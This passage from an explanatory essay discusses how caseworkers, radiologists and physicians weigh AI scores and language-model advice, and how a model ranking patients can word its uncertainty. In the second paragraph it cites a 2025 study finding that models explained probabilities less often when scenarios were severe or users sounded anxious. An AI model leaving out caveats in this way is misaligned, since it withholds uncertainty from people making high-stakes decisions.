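Trained staff also know more about their cases than the film participants knew about theirs. The child-protection workers in Douglas County often found reasons to discount scores that contradicted their own judgement, and the radiologists reading X-rays gave the AI's probabilities too little weight. The 46 physicians were less resistant to the language model, perhaps because it can give reasons and citations, while the caseworkers had only a number and a chart. The danger is probably greatest when new or overstretched staff read the model's reply before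 looking at the patient.

A written reply has room for caveats that a dashboard doesn't, but a language model may omit them when they matter most. According to a 2025 study cited in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, language models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious. A long caveat can also increase readers' trust if they take its length as a sign of care. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, a reply as short as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]" lowered people's belief that the answer was correct.

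A ranking needs more than one such warning, because some parts can be more uncertain than others. In the earlier example with three patients, the five runs agreed that C came below B but disagreed about the order of A and B. If the model wrote "I'm 70% sure of this order", the nurse couldn't tell which pair to check. If it wrote "C can wait longest, but I'm not sure whether A or B should go first", she would know to check the order of A and B.
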